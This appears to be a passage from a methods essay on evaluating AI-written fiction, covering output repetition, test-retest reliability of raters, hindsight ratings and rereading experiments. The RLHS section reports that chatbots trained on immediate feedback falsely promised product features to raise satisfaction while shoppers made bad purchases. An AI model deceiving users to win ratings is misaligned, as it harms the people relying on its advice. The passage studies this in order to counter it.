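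The choice of measure can reverse the trend. Between 2024 and 2026, the average distance between models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured with sentence matching. The prompts were general requests to chatbots, and many of the models were small, so the trends may not hold for fiction by the best models.

### How much similarity comes from the prompt

Two stories about a parachute that fails to open will resemble each other whoever writes them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that a well-known paper on machine repetition didn't allow enough for this. That paper, *Artificial Hivemind* by Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), reported that models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. It treated an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared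 the similarity of these answers with that of answers to unrelated prompts.

Almost any two answers to the same prompt would look alike by that standard, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked for pairs that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". They found these pairs by grouping embeddings and by having a language model label the main idea of each answer.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
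|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* | Not given | 61% |

Much, but not all, of the similarity therefore comes from sharing a prompt. Pairs in the original paper passed the 0.8 mark two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The correction may also be too large, because models wrote all the pairs with different ideas. If models tend to answer a given prompt in similar ways, the new baseline includes that similarity as if it came from the prompt alone.

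The reanalysis also shows why the evaluator should choose prompts in advance. The original paper's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics and found that time was among those with the least varied answers. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 81% of the answers compared it to a river.

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and the original paper didn't measure how often they do it today, so this result may not show a failure of imagination. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

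This objection has much less force against Thennal D K and Hatzel, because their human and machine stories answered the same prompts. It also has less force against Azad and Baten, who compared machine stories with 87 human stories by different authors, written for three prompts that asked for about 100 words. They divided the average distance between machine texts by the average distance between human texts:

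$$\rho = \frac{1 - \kappa_{\text{model}}}{1 - \kappa_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average similarity between two texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. A ratio of 1 means a model's texts are as varied as those of the human authors. For stories, the ratio was 0.37 for GPT-5.4, 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A similar ratio, calculated from the distances in Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, is 0.42 for ordinary Llama and 0.76 after DivLM training.

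The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. When Azad and Baten compared plot summaries instead of full stories, the ratios rose to between 0.51 and 0.59. When they asked for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe, Claude's ratio was 0.31 measured with embeddings but 0.72 when they counted how often two answers contained the same idea. All of these ratios are below 1, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

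### Why SlopBench finds models more varied than people

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Eighteen models wrote up to ten answers to each of 112 tasks, covering emails, social media posts, essays and workplace chat. The researchers measured vocabulary with MTLD, which is higher when a text goes on longer before its words become repetitive. Every model scored higher than the human texts in all four categories.

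MTLD measures variety within one text, so a model can use many different words in each email and still write nearly the same email ten times. *SlopBench* tests for this by checking how often a model's answers to one task begin with the same five words. The most common opening accounted for about 32% of answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92% from Mistral Large, even though Mistral Large's vocabulary score was about average for the models. After a correction for the fact that the most common opening would have a share of 10% even if all ten answers opened differently, scores ranged from 24.8 to 91.2.

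The task also affects how often models repeat openings. Differences between tasks accounted for 39% of the variation that the analysis could explain, and differences between models accounted for the rest. When the researchers removed greetings, Mistral Large's score fell only to 90.0, so greetings explain little of it.

The human texts are also a weak baseline. They were old emails from the energy company Enron, tweets, blog posts and Discord messages, and none were written for the benchmark's tasks. Many were very short, which can distort MTLD. The comparison is fairest for emails, because the human and model emails were similar in length. The models scored from 107 to 150 on emails and the human texts scored 101.5, so the lowest-scoring model was only slightly higher.

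| Study | What it compares | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thennal D K and Hatzel | Plots of stories from one prompt | Reddit stories from the same prompts | Machine stories much more alike |
| Azad and Baten | Meaning of texts from one prompt | Texts by different people from the same prompts | Machine texts less varied |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Meaning of answers to one prompt | None | Much of the similarity comes from the prompt |
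| Roongta and colleagues | Vocabulary within each text | Unrelated texts from before ChatGPT | Machine texts more varied |

The first two studies share a limitation because they compare one model with a crowd of people. This comparison suits a magazine that might replace fifty contributors with one model, but is less suitable for a publisher choosing between a model and one novelist, since a novelist also returns to favorite plots and phrases. A fair test would need several stories by each of many authors, which none of these studies has. The Reddit writers in Thennal D K and Hatzel's study were also a selected group, because stories may need to stand out to earn 100 upvotes.

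### Does variety matter to someone who reads one text?

A source's habits do no direct harm to a reader who sees only one of its stories. If the source often uses a letter from a dead parent, that reader sees the letter at most once. A parent who wants one bedtime story should choose it for its quality, even if its source scores low for variety.

Someone who requests several drafts and keeps the best one also ends up with a single text, but benefits from variety among the drafts. Suppose the reader's ratings of drafts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five unrelated drafts will then be, on average, 1.16 points above the mean. If the drafts are so alike that their ratings correlate at 0.75, the gain is only 0.58 points. Variety helps only if the drafts differ in ways that matter to the reader, which five stories with different heroes but the same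 dull plot would not.

People may also read more from one source than they realize. If many writers use the same model, their readers can find the name Elara in stories credited to different authors. Reif and colleagues note that people now cite the name Elara Voss as a sign of AI-generated text, so a writer who uses it may lose readers even if the story is good.

Azad and Baten describe the writer's side of this with a formula. If $X$ other writers use the same model for the same task, the expected loss is

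$$C = \gamma\left(1 - e^{-X\Delta}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the value of being distinctive, and $\Delta$ is how much more alike the model's texts are than human texts. For the models and tasks in the study, a writer loses 12% to 28% of the value of being distinctive if there is one other user, and 73% to 96% if there are ten. These percentages are only illustrations, because the formula treats a difference in average similarity as the probability that two texts overlap. For the bedtime story, $\gamma$ is close to zero, so the loss is too.

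Efforts to increase variety can also make individual texts worse. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most common names, the models often invented strange ones. The share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in official American records fell from 52% to 20%. Some replacements were themselves overused, and one model used Hemlock 44 times. The method that rejected overused names kept the share at 44%. Someone who reads only one story might well prefer a character named Elara to one named Hemlock, so an evaluator who tests a remedy for repetition should also have new readers judge the stories one at a time.

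## Asking readers to repeat a rating after a delay

Test-retest agreement is how often a reader gives the same judgment of the same text after a delay. A reader with a firm preference between two texts should choose the same one again, while a reader who is guessing will do so only half the time. Measuring this can help show whether the general readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues agreed so little because their tastes differed or because they were guessing.

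### Three kinds of second rating

The evaluator can show readers the text again and repeat the original question. This is the usual way to measure reliability, since only the time of the rating changes. However, rereading the text may itself change a reader's rating.

The evaluator can ask about the text from memory, without showing it again, to measure the impression it left. A reader who remembers giving a story an 8 may write 8 again, so it helps to ask a different question, such as which of five stories the reader would recommend to a friend. The form should identify each story by its title or first line, because a plot summary would remind readers of what they had forgotten. It should also accept "I don't remember it" as an answer, and those answers should be counted, because dropping them would favor a story that a few readers loved and most forgot.

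A delay gives readers time to learn the consequences of using a text. Someone who rated a recipe highly may change their mind after cooking the dish. The second rating then reflects new information, so a difference between the two needn't be an error. Fiction has fewer consequences of this kind, but a reader may well think less of the first book in a trilogy after finding out that the third never solves its mystery.

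### Running the second session

*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) provides a good model, although its subject is hate speech. German speakers who were fluent in English labeled 96 short texts as hateful or not, then labeled them again two to eight weeks later. The team varied the order of the texts, shuffled the answer options and added four clear-cut texts to each round to check attention. The 22 people who passed every check gave the same label both times in 74.5% of cases, for a kappa of 0.49.

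When readers judge pairs of stories a second time, the evaluator should hide their earlier answers and swap left and right for a random half of the pairs. Without the swap, a reader who always picks the story on the left will look perfectly consistent. If readers repeat their earlier choices less often on the swapped pairs, position is affecting their votes. Mixing in new pairs makes it harder for readers to answer from memory. If the writer has revised some stories between sessions, the evaluator also needs unchanged stories as controls, to show how much ratings change without revision.

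The delay has to be long enough for readers to forget their answers but short enough that their tastes stay the same. Meadows and Billington's review of research on marking describes the same problem with retaking exams, where candidates remember the questions after a short interval and have learned more after a long one. Repeats within one session are easy to arrange, and Qiu and colleagues got identical scores in 16 to 19 of 24 such repeats, but memory may explain part of the agreement.

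In the hate speech experiment, agreement did not decline further after the first two weeks, though the data were limited. People saw half the texts in the other language the second time, and they were no less consistent on those (76.9%, compared with 72.3% for the same language). Recognizing the exact wording therefore probably did little to raise agreement. Two weeks is a reasonable delay for short passages. Readers may remember a striking story for much longer, so the evaluator should ask them at the end which of their earlier answers they remember.

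The share of labels each reader repeats is also worth checking. One participant passed the attention checks but repeated only 20% of their labels, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A share that low suggests a cause other than ordinary inconsistency, such as a mix-up between the labels.

### The memory-use preference study

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small test in which participants repeated their choices between two chatbot answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. One answer drew on stored information about them, and the other did not. The figures are only a rough guide for fiction because the answers were not literary writing.

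Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time:

| Strength of first preference | Same answer preferred again | Agreement | Implied $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.85 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.80 |

The last column comes from a simple model of noise. Suppose that a reader has a stable preference in every pair, and that each judgment matches it with probability $p$. Two judgments agree if both match the preference or both miss it:

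$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68$$

The solution is $p = 0.8$. (The equation also has the solution 0.2, which would mean that readers usually choose the answer they like less.) For any rate of agreement $A$ of at least 50%,

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 68% is therefore consistent with each judgment having an 80% chance of being right. The model assumes that $p$ is the same for every pair and that errors in the two sessions are independent. If people remembered some of their earlier answers, this inflated the agreement, and the real $p$ is lower.

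The assumption that $p$ is the same for every pair matters even more. Readers would also agree with themselves 68% of the time if they had a firm preference in 36% of pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, since $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$. Counting a coin toss as matching a reader's preference half the time, the average judgment would then match only 68% of the time instead of 80%. The truth may lie between these cases, because people seemed more consistent when their first preference was strong.

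The model also leaves out ties. In all 75 comparisons, the reader first preferred one side, but the scale allowed "about the same". Answering "about the same" the second time counted as a change, so some of the 24 disagreements may come from readers who became indifferent rather than switching sides.

The sample is very small. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for agreement would run from about 57% to 77%, which puts $p$ between 0.68 and 0.87. The real uncertainty is greater because only ten people made them. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance ($p$-value about 0.17).

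The research team nevertheless dropped slight preferences when testing its reward model because it considered them too inconsistent. It then compared the model's 72.8% accuracy with the 73.9% agreement for strong preferences. This comparison understates how much the model could improve. Noise in both of a reader's judgments lowers their agreement, while a model that correctly predicted every stable preference would add no noise of its own. By the calculation above, such a model would match a single judgment about 85% of the time.

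### What noise does to a comparison

Noise pulls win rates towards 50%. If 70% of readers truly prefer story A and $p$ is 0.8, A's expected share of the votes is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

Adding readers makes the 62% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 70%. The better-liked story still wins, but the measured margin is too small.

Test-retest agreement can also show how much of the disagreement between readers is noise. If two readers have the same stable preference in a share $s$ of pairs, they will agree in

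$$sA + (1-s)(1-A)$$

of them, where $A$ is each reader's agreement with themselves. In the hate speech experiment, $A$ was 0.745 and two different people agreed 64.2% of the time, so $s$ is about 0.79. Without noise, they would have disagreed on roughly 21% of texts instead of 36%. This estimate rests on the same simple model, but it suggests that a good part of what looked like a difference of opinion was inconsistency.

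At the general readers' lowest kappa, two of them would agree on about 54% of pairs, but this low agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often each would repeat their own votes. If each would repeat 68% of them, the same calculation implies that the two share a preference in only 61% of pairs, so their tastes differ a lot. With a repeat rate of only 55%, they share a preference in 90% of pairs, and nearly all their disagreement comes from guessing.

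### How often researchers check

Few researchers collect the data for this calculation. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers (less than 0.07%) reported test-retest agreement. Many of the other papers had no use for it. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Fifteen didn't give enough information to work out the delay, and most of the rest had raters repeat the items in the same session.

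Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Very few had measured test-retest agreement. One asked whether it meant checking your own work and added, "I don't know that that's ever been done". Another called it "low-hanging fruit" for judging an annotator's quality. A third thought it especially important for subjective tasks, because people's understanding of what they are coding changes as they work. The paper notes that researchers have no agreed practice, even on how long to wait between ratings.

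*Consistency is Key* proposes checking both whether readers agree with each other and whether each reader gives the same answer again later. If readers disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, they probably have different perspectives. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the readers may be careless. The team tested this with 16 people, who labeled 200 texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on, and did so twice, two weeks apart. The 16 people agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time.

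Two researchers then classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these categories did not predict either kind of agreement. This was a weak test of the idea, because the researchers had trouble agreeing on the categories themselves (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47). For now, repeat ratings are better evidence of how much readers' judgments change than of why they change.

### Retests of exam marking and literary reading

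*Marker Reliability in the Irish Leaving Certificate* (Macnamara and Madaus, 1969) covered nine subjects in Ireland's school-leaving exam. The researchers photocopied 40 scripts from each exam. In each subject, one examiner marked the scripts in the usual way and again after Christmas, without knowing beforehand that there would be a second marking. A second examiner marked another set of copies.

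The study separates a general shift, in which an examiner becomes stricter or more lenient overall, from random fluctuation around that shift. In the lower-level English exam, marked out of 400, the second examiner gave 41.5 fewer marks on average than the first. When the first examiner repeated the marking, the average fell by 4.7. But the differences between that examiner's two marks for each script had a standard deviation of 19.3, not much below the 23.0 between two examiners. The pass mark was 160, and a student with 200 marks had about a one in twenty chance of getting less than 157 or more than 233 when the same examiner marked the script again.

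Macnamara and Madaus concluded that, across all subjects, one examiner marking on two occasions was scarcely more reliable than two examiners. The higher-level English exam was an exception, with a standard deviation of 13.6 for one examiner and 29.6 for two. Only one examiner per exam repeated the marking, so such differences may reflect the individual examiners. An evaluator of stories can use the same method by subtracting each reader's second scores from the first, then reporting the average and spread of the differences separately.

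*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports a detailed but very small retest of literary reading. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between sessions (kappa) was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the functions, even though the expert had invented the scheme.

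The changes showed a pattern in two of the myths, where the expert often started the same function one step earlier or later than before. Kappa counts this near miss as a complete disagreement, so evaluators should look at how answers changed as well as how many did. Shvets also suggests that stable boundaries with unstable labels could help distinguish human annotations from a model's. But one reader is far too few to establish that, and the models repeated the task almost at once, while the human waited weeks or months.

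### Ratings after the outcome is known

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied advice whose value becomes clear only later. A shopper might tell a chatbot that a television must have 8K resolution. If the chatbot falsely promises that a model has it, the shopper leaves satisfied and finds out after buying. The immediate rating depends on what the shopper believes, while a hindsight rating depends on what happened:

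$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

Here $U(s)$ is the value of outcome $s$ to the user, $b$ is the user's belief after the conversation, and $P$ is the distribution of outcomes predicted without using the conversation. A chatbot can raise the immediate value by making the user too optimistic, but this does not improve the outcomes in $P$.

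The team trained small Llama models from Meta on 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger Llama model played the shopper, made the purchase and chose the better of two conversations. In one version it chose straight after the conversation, and in the other it first saw a simulated outcome. The team trained with both proximal policy optimization (PPO), which relies on a reward model, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the choices.

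True utility was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. The results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task were as follows, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
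| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, PPO and DPO both produced simulated shoppers who were very satisfied but made bad purchases, and PPO did more damage. Hindsight still helped when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, with a utility of 0.12 under PPO. The same pattern appeared in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

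Two hundred human participants then tried two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and the team counted a return as regret.

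| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings showed no clear difference between the chatbots, while the hindsight ratings differed by more than a point. Because people were randomly assigned to the chatbots, this is good evidence that ratings made after the outcome can show a difference that immediate ratings miss. However, people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. If their ratings stayed about the same, the average drop of 1.09 points understates how much buyers lowered theirs.

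The experiment is weaker evidence about fiction, because much of a story's value lies in reading it and not in a later decision. The closest parallel is a reader's rating of an opening chapter. That rating is partly a prediction about the rest of the book, and a writer can raise it by creating expectations that the later chapters don't meet. Evaluators can ask the reader to rate the opening again after finishing the book.

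### Telling noise from a change of mind

A changed rating may reflect noise, a change of taste or new information. To isolate the effect of new information, the evaluator randomly divides readers into two groups, gives the information to only one, and has both rate again after the same delay. Suppose both groups first give a story an average rating of 7.0. If the informed group's average falls to 6.0 and the other group's falls to 6.7, the information accounts for 0.7 points of the informed group's drop, and the remaining 0.3 would have occurred anyway.

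Separating noise from a change of taste takes at least three ratings. If readers have stable preferences and make independent errors, their first and third ratings should agree as often as their first and second. If their tastes are drifting, the first and third should agree less often. But with $p = 0.8$ and 15% of preferences reversing between sessions, agreement would be about 63% between the first and second ratings and 59% between the first and third. Detecting that gap would take thousands of judgments.

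A shift in the average is easier to detect. As with drift during a single job, lower ratings for unchanged stories suggest that readers have become stricter, tired, or bored with that kind of story. Adding a few new stories to the second session, and also giving them to newcomers, helps narrow down the cause. If returning readers rate the new stories lower than newcomers do, the change lies in how they judge rather than in their opinion of the old stories. An unchanged average doesn't prove that tastes are stable, because some readers may like a story more than before while others like it less.

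## Asking readers to read a text twice

A second reading can change a rating because the reader notices more. Critics often hold that good writing improves on rereading because there is more in it to discover, while weak writing has nothing left to offer and becomes tiresome. To test this, an evaluator has people read a text and rate it, then read it again and rate it again. The rereading gain is the second rating minus the first:

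$$G = R_2 - R_1$$

To compare texts A and B, the evaluator subtracts B's average gain from A's:

$$D = (\bar{R}_{A2} - \bar{R}_{A1}) - (\bar{R}_{B2} - \bar{R}_{B1})$$

If story A's rating rises from 5.0 on the first reading to 5.6 on the second, and story B's rises from 6.0 to 6.1, A's gain is 0.5 larger than B's, but readers rate B higher both times. The gain measures how much a text's rating rises with rereading, not how good the text is, so evaluators should publish both ratings alongside it.

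The gain is useful because it cancels out anything that affects both ratings equally. A reader who loves crime stories may give one an extra point, but will probably do so both times.

### The Borges experiment

Dixon, Bortolussi and colleagues developed this method in *Literary processing and interpretation* (1993) to test whether the effects of literature emerge over time. They recruited 45 psychology students at the University of Alberta who had taken at most one university course in literature. About half read "Emma Zunz", a story of about 2,100 words by Jorge Luis Borges in which a young woman kills the man she blames for her father's ruin. The others read a murder story from a true-detective magazine. The students answered on seven-point scales whether the story was good literature, whether they enjoyed it and whether they would recommend it. Then they reread it and answered again.

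In a second experiment, 48 other students did the same with altered versions. Borges's narrator often professes not to know what Emma thought or did, and the researchers rewrote 17 passages to remove this uncertainty. For example, "Perhaps it comforted her" became "It comforted her". They also added similar expressions of doubt to the detective story. Averaged over the three questions, the ratings were as follows:

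| Story | First reading | Second reading | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borges, original | 3.62 | 4.47 | 0.85 |
| Borges, uncertainty removed | 4.00 | 4.42 | 0.42 |
| Detective story, original | 4.09 | 4.29 | 0.20 |
| Detective story, uncertainty added | 3.26 | 3.28 | 0.01 |

The original Borges story gained 0.65 points more on a second reading than the original detective story did (95% interval 0.10 to 1.19). Students initially preferred the detective story, so rating the stories only once would have reversed their ranking.

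Dixon and colleagues then divided the students into those who read for pleasure for more than three hours a week and those who read less. Among the frequent readers, removing the uncertainty reduced the gain by 0.93 points (0.16 to 1.70), leaving almost none. Among the infrequent readers, it made no clear difference, and they gained on both versions, although the experiment is sometimes summarized as finding a gain only among frequent readers of the original story.

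This evidence is interesting but limited. The comparison between frequent readers rests on roughly a dozen people per version, and students were not randomly assigned to the original or the rewritten story, because the two versions belonged to separate experiments. After two readings, students rated both versions of the Borges story about equally, at 4.47 and 4.42, and the original gained more because it started lower. The narrator's doubts may have made the story harder to like at first without making it better in the end.

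### Does better understanding explain the gain?

*Understanding and Appreciating Literary Texts Through Rereading* (Kuijpers and Hakemulder, 2017) reports that later experiments with a poem by Vladimir Nabokov, lines of poetry and film scenes from Shakespeare found the same general pattern. But none established what readers gained from the second encounter. Readers might come to admire the style or simply follow the plot better, which could happen with any story.

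Kuijpers and Hakemulder ran three experiments to separate these explanations. People read either an original literary text or a plainer version. They answered seven questions about appreciation, such as whether the story was beautiful or exciting, and five about comprehension, such as whether they could follow its thread. The comprehension score measures how well people felt they understood the story, which may differ from their actual understanding.

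The first experiment repeated the Borges comparison in Dutch with 97 language and literature students. Some reread the story immediately and others a week later. The second experiment used the opening pages of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* with 51 book club members, and the third used part of Ambrose Bierce's "An Occurrence at Owl Creek Bridge" with 49 friends and relatives of students.

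For the Rushdie and Bierce texts, the researchers removed as much foregrounding as they could. Foregrounding is language that departs from ordinary usage and draws attention to itself, such as metaphor, repetition or odd punctuation. Rushdie's narrator says that at his birth "Clockhands joined palms in respectful greeting", while the plain version says only that he was born at midnight. The gains were:

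| Text | Comprehension, original | Comprehension, plain | Appreciation, original | Appreciation, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borges, reread at once | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Borges, reread after a week | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Rushdie | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Bierce | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.06 | −0.08 |

Appreciation did not rise significantly more for the originals than for the plain versions in any experiment. Each experiment was small, so the four comparisons are more informative when combined. Weighted by precision, they give the originals an advantage of −0.05 points (95% interval about −0.27 to 0.17). A large general benefit from literary style is therefore unlikely for texts and readers like these.

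The prediction didn't hold consistently among experienced readers either. Kuijpers and Hakemulder measured reading experience with the Author Recognition Test, in which people pick real authors from a list that includes invented names to discourage them from exaggerating how much they read. Experienced readers given the Rushdie text gained somewhat more from the original, as in the 1993 experiment, but for those given Borges or Bierce, the versions hardly differed.

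The paper concludes that gains in appreciation come with gains in perceived comprehension. In the three experiments, one extra point of perceived comprehension went with 0.44, 0.53 and 0.37 extra points of appreciation. This link explains a rereading gain only if the same person likes a story more after coming to understand it better. It could also arise because people who find a story clear like it more than people who find it confusing, and the statistical model, as the paper describes it, doesn't separate the two patterns.

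The averages in the table fit the comprehension explanation only partly. Readers of Bierce felt they understood the story better the second time but did not like it more. Comprehension rose about three times as much for Rushdie's original as for the plain version, yet appreciation rose equally for both. Readers also liked the original more than its low comprehension scores would predict, and Kuijpers and Hakemulder suggest that these committed readers may have responded to the style after all.

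A better test would change readers' understanding directly. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026) comes close. In its experiment, some participants received AI interpretations of three poems. Inexperienced readers who saw one interpretation enjoyed and appreciated the poems more than those who saw none, but experienced readers did not, and offering several interpretations didn't help overall. Because participants were randomly assigned, the interpretation caused the difference, though it may have done so by giving people confidence as well as understanding. An evaluator could similarly give some readers a short explanatory note before they first read a story. If they rate the story as highly as other people do after two readings, the gain from rereading probably came mostly from better comprehension.

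### Short passages and sonnets

van Peer and Chesnokova (2018), in *Reading and Rereading*, tested whether canonical writing gains on rereading and popular fiction loses. They used one passage each from Lee Stafford's romance *When Love Awakes*, Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs. Dalloway*. The Austen passage renames Elizabeth and Darcy as Julia and Robert, presumably to make it harder to recognize.

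In Kyiv, 55 people, mostly master's students of English, read the passages three times over two days. Their ratings did not differ significantly between texts or readings. In Belgium, 39 people with an average age above 60 read Dutch translations, then reread them two hours later and again after a week. They rated Austen and Woolf significantly higher than the romance only on the second reading.

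This result is weaker support for the hypothesis than it appears, because no passage's own rating changed significantly from one reading to another. A gap can be significant on the second reading and not on the first even if it grew very little. All three passages were also rated lower after a week than on the second reading. Van Peer and Chesnokova therefore conclude that the results did not support the prediction.

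The passages were only 103 to 124 words long, so a second reading could uncover little. The Kyiv students were also reading in a foreign language, which gives comprehension a larger role. The two studies are therefore weak evidence about stories, but they give a reason not to test the idea on excerpts.

Poems are a fairer short test because they are complete. Xue, Jacobs and Lüdtke (2020), in *What Is the Difference?*, had 25 native English speakers read two of Shakespeare's sonnets while a camera tracked their eyes. After reading a sonnet once, participants answered questions, paraphrased it aloud line by line, and then read it again. The share who correctly identified its topic rose from 60% to 84%, and the average time spent on a word fell from 740 to 474 milliseconds. But liking rose only from 3.32 to 3.52 out of 5, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.077$).

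### Repeated exposure to bad paintings

People often come to like things more just because they have seen them before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In 2003 James Cutting briefly showed students Impressionist paintings, and showed the lesser-known works four times as often as the famous ones. These students chose the lesser-known paintings more often than students who had not seen them. If familiarity alone increases liking, readers may like a text more on a second reading for reasons unrelated to its quality.

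Cutting used only respectable paintings. Meskin, Moore and colleagues, in *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, describe an experiment that added bad ones. They compared the Victorian painter John Everett Millais with Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics widely despise. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings during seven weeks of classes, then rated 60 images from 1 to 10. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* adds that some paintings appeared once and others four or five times, and that a control group saw none of them before the ratings.

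The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. For Millais, the Tennessee release reports no significant change, while a member of the team says in the Leeds release that students liked his paintings more as they saw them more often. Both could be true if the increase was small. Either way, seeing a painting more often did not always make students like it more.

Meskin and colleagues argue that repeated viewing let students see what was wrong with the Kinkades. That is plausible, but the experiment compared only two artists, who differ in more than quality. Bright colors may tire viewers faster than muted ones, even in good paintings. They also propose repeated exposure as a rough test of whether art is bad. They mention that they dropped the painter Armen Eloyan from a planned follow-up because his work "grew on us". Choosing examples this way would make the theory hard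 to refute, since any bad painting that people came to like would no longer count as bad.

The experiment's main relevance to prose is that it shows repetition can lower ratings of weak work, the half of the hypothesis that the Borges experiment did not demonstrate. It gives little indication of how large the effect would be for prose, because a viewer takes in a painting at a glance, whereas rereading a story takes several minutes of effort and the reader already knows the ending. Seeing a picture during a lecture also requires no judgment. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* suggests that this matters, because ratings tend to rise after passive exposure but fall when people judge the same thing repeatedly, as they do in the usual rereading experiment.

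### Calculating the number of readers

Gains are noisy because they include the error in two ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on each occasion and the two occasions correlate at $\rho$, the standard deviation of the gain is

$$\sigma_G = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With a rating spread of 1.5 points and a test-retest correlation of 0.7, this comes to about 1.16. Suppose that one group of readers reads text A twice and another reads text B twice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in gains of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

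$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_G^2}{\delta^2}$$

readers. For a difference of 0.3 points, this is $2 \times 7.85 \times 1.35 / 0.09$, or about 235 readers per group. The correlation makes a large difference to the answer:

| Test-retest correlation | Readers per group for a 0.3-point difference | For a 0.5-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 390 | About 140 |
| 0.7 | About 235 | About 85 |
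| 0.9 | About 80 | About 30 |

Averaging the answers to several questions reduces noise. Kuijpers and Hakemulder averaged seven questions, and the standard deviation of gains in appreciation ranged from 0.66 to 1.01 across their experiments. With that much variation, detecting a 0.3-point difference requires between 76 and 178 readers per group. Their groups averaged about 25 readers, so none of their experiments could reliably detect a difference of this size on its own.

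Having the same people read both texts halves the number of readers needed, to 235 in total, if a reader's gain on one text is unrelated to their gain on the other. Each person then has to read twice as much. If people who gain more on one text also tend to gain more on the other, even fewer readers are needed.

### What else can change a second rating

Subtracting one text's gain from another's removes only the influences that affect both equally. A difficult story leaves more room for comprehension to improve than an easy one, so it may gain more even if its difficulty comes from clumsy writing. Evaluators should ask about comprehension after each reading and try to compare texts that readers find about equally hard the first time. A few factual questions would help show whether readers understand more or only feel that they do.

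Familiarity can make a text easier and more pleasant to read even if the reader finds no new merit in it. Comparison with a familiar control text corrects for this effect only if both texts benefit equally from familiarity. More readings help to distinguish the effect from a lasting gain, because the pleasure of familiarity often fades with repetition.

Boredom can lower ratings on a second reading. In the study by Xue and colleagues, participants' average willingness to read a sonnet again fell from 3.78 out of 5 after the first reading to 3.18 after the second. They had also answered a questionnaire and paraphrased every line, so they may have been tired of the procedure rather than the poem. A long delay between readings, short questionnaires and few texts per session reduce boredom.

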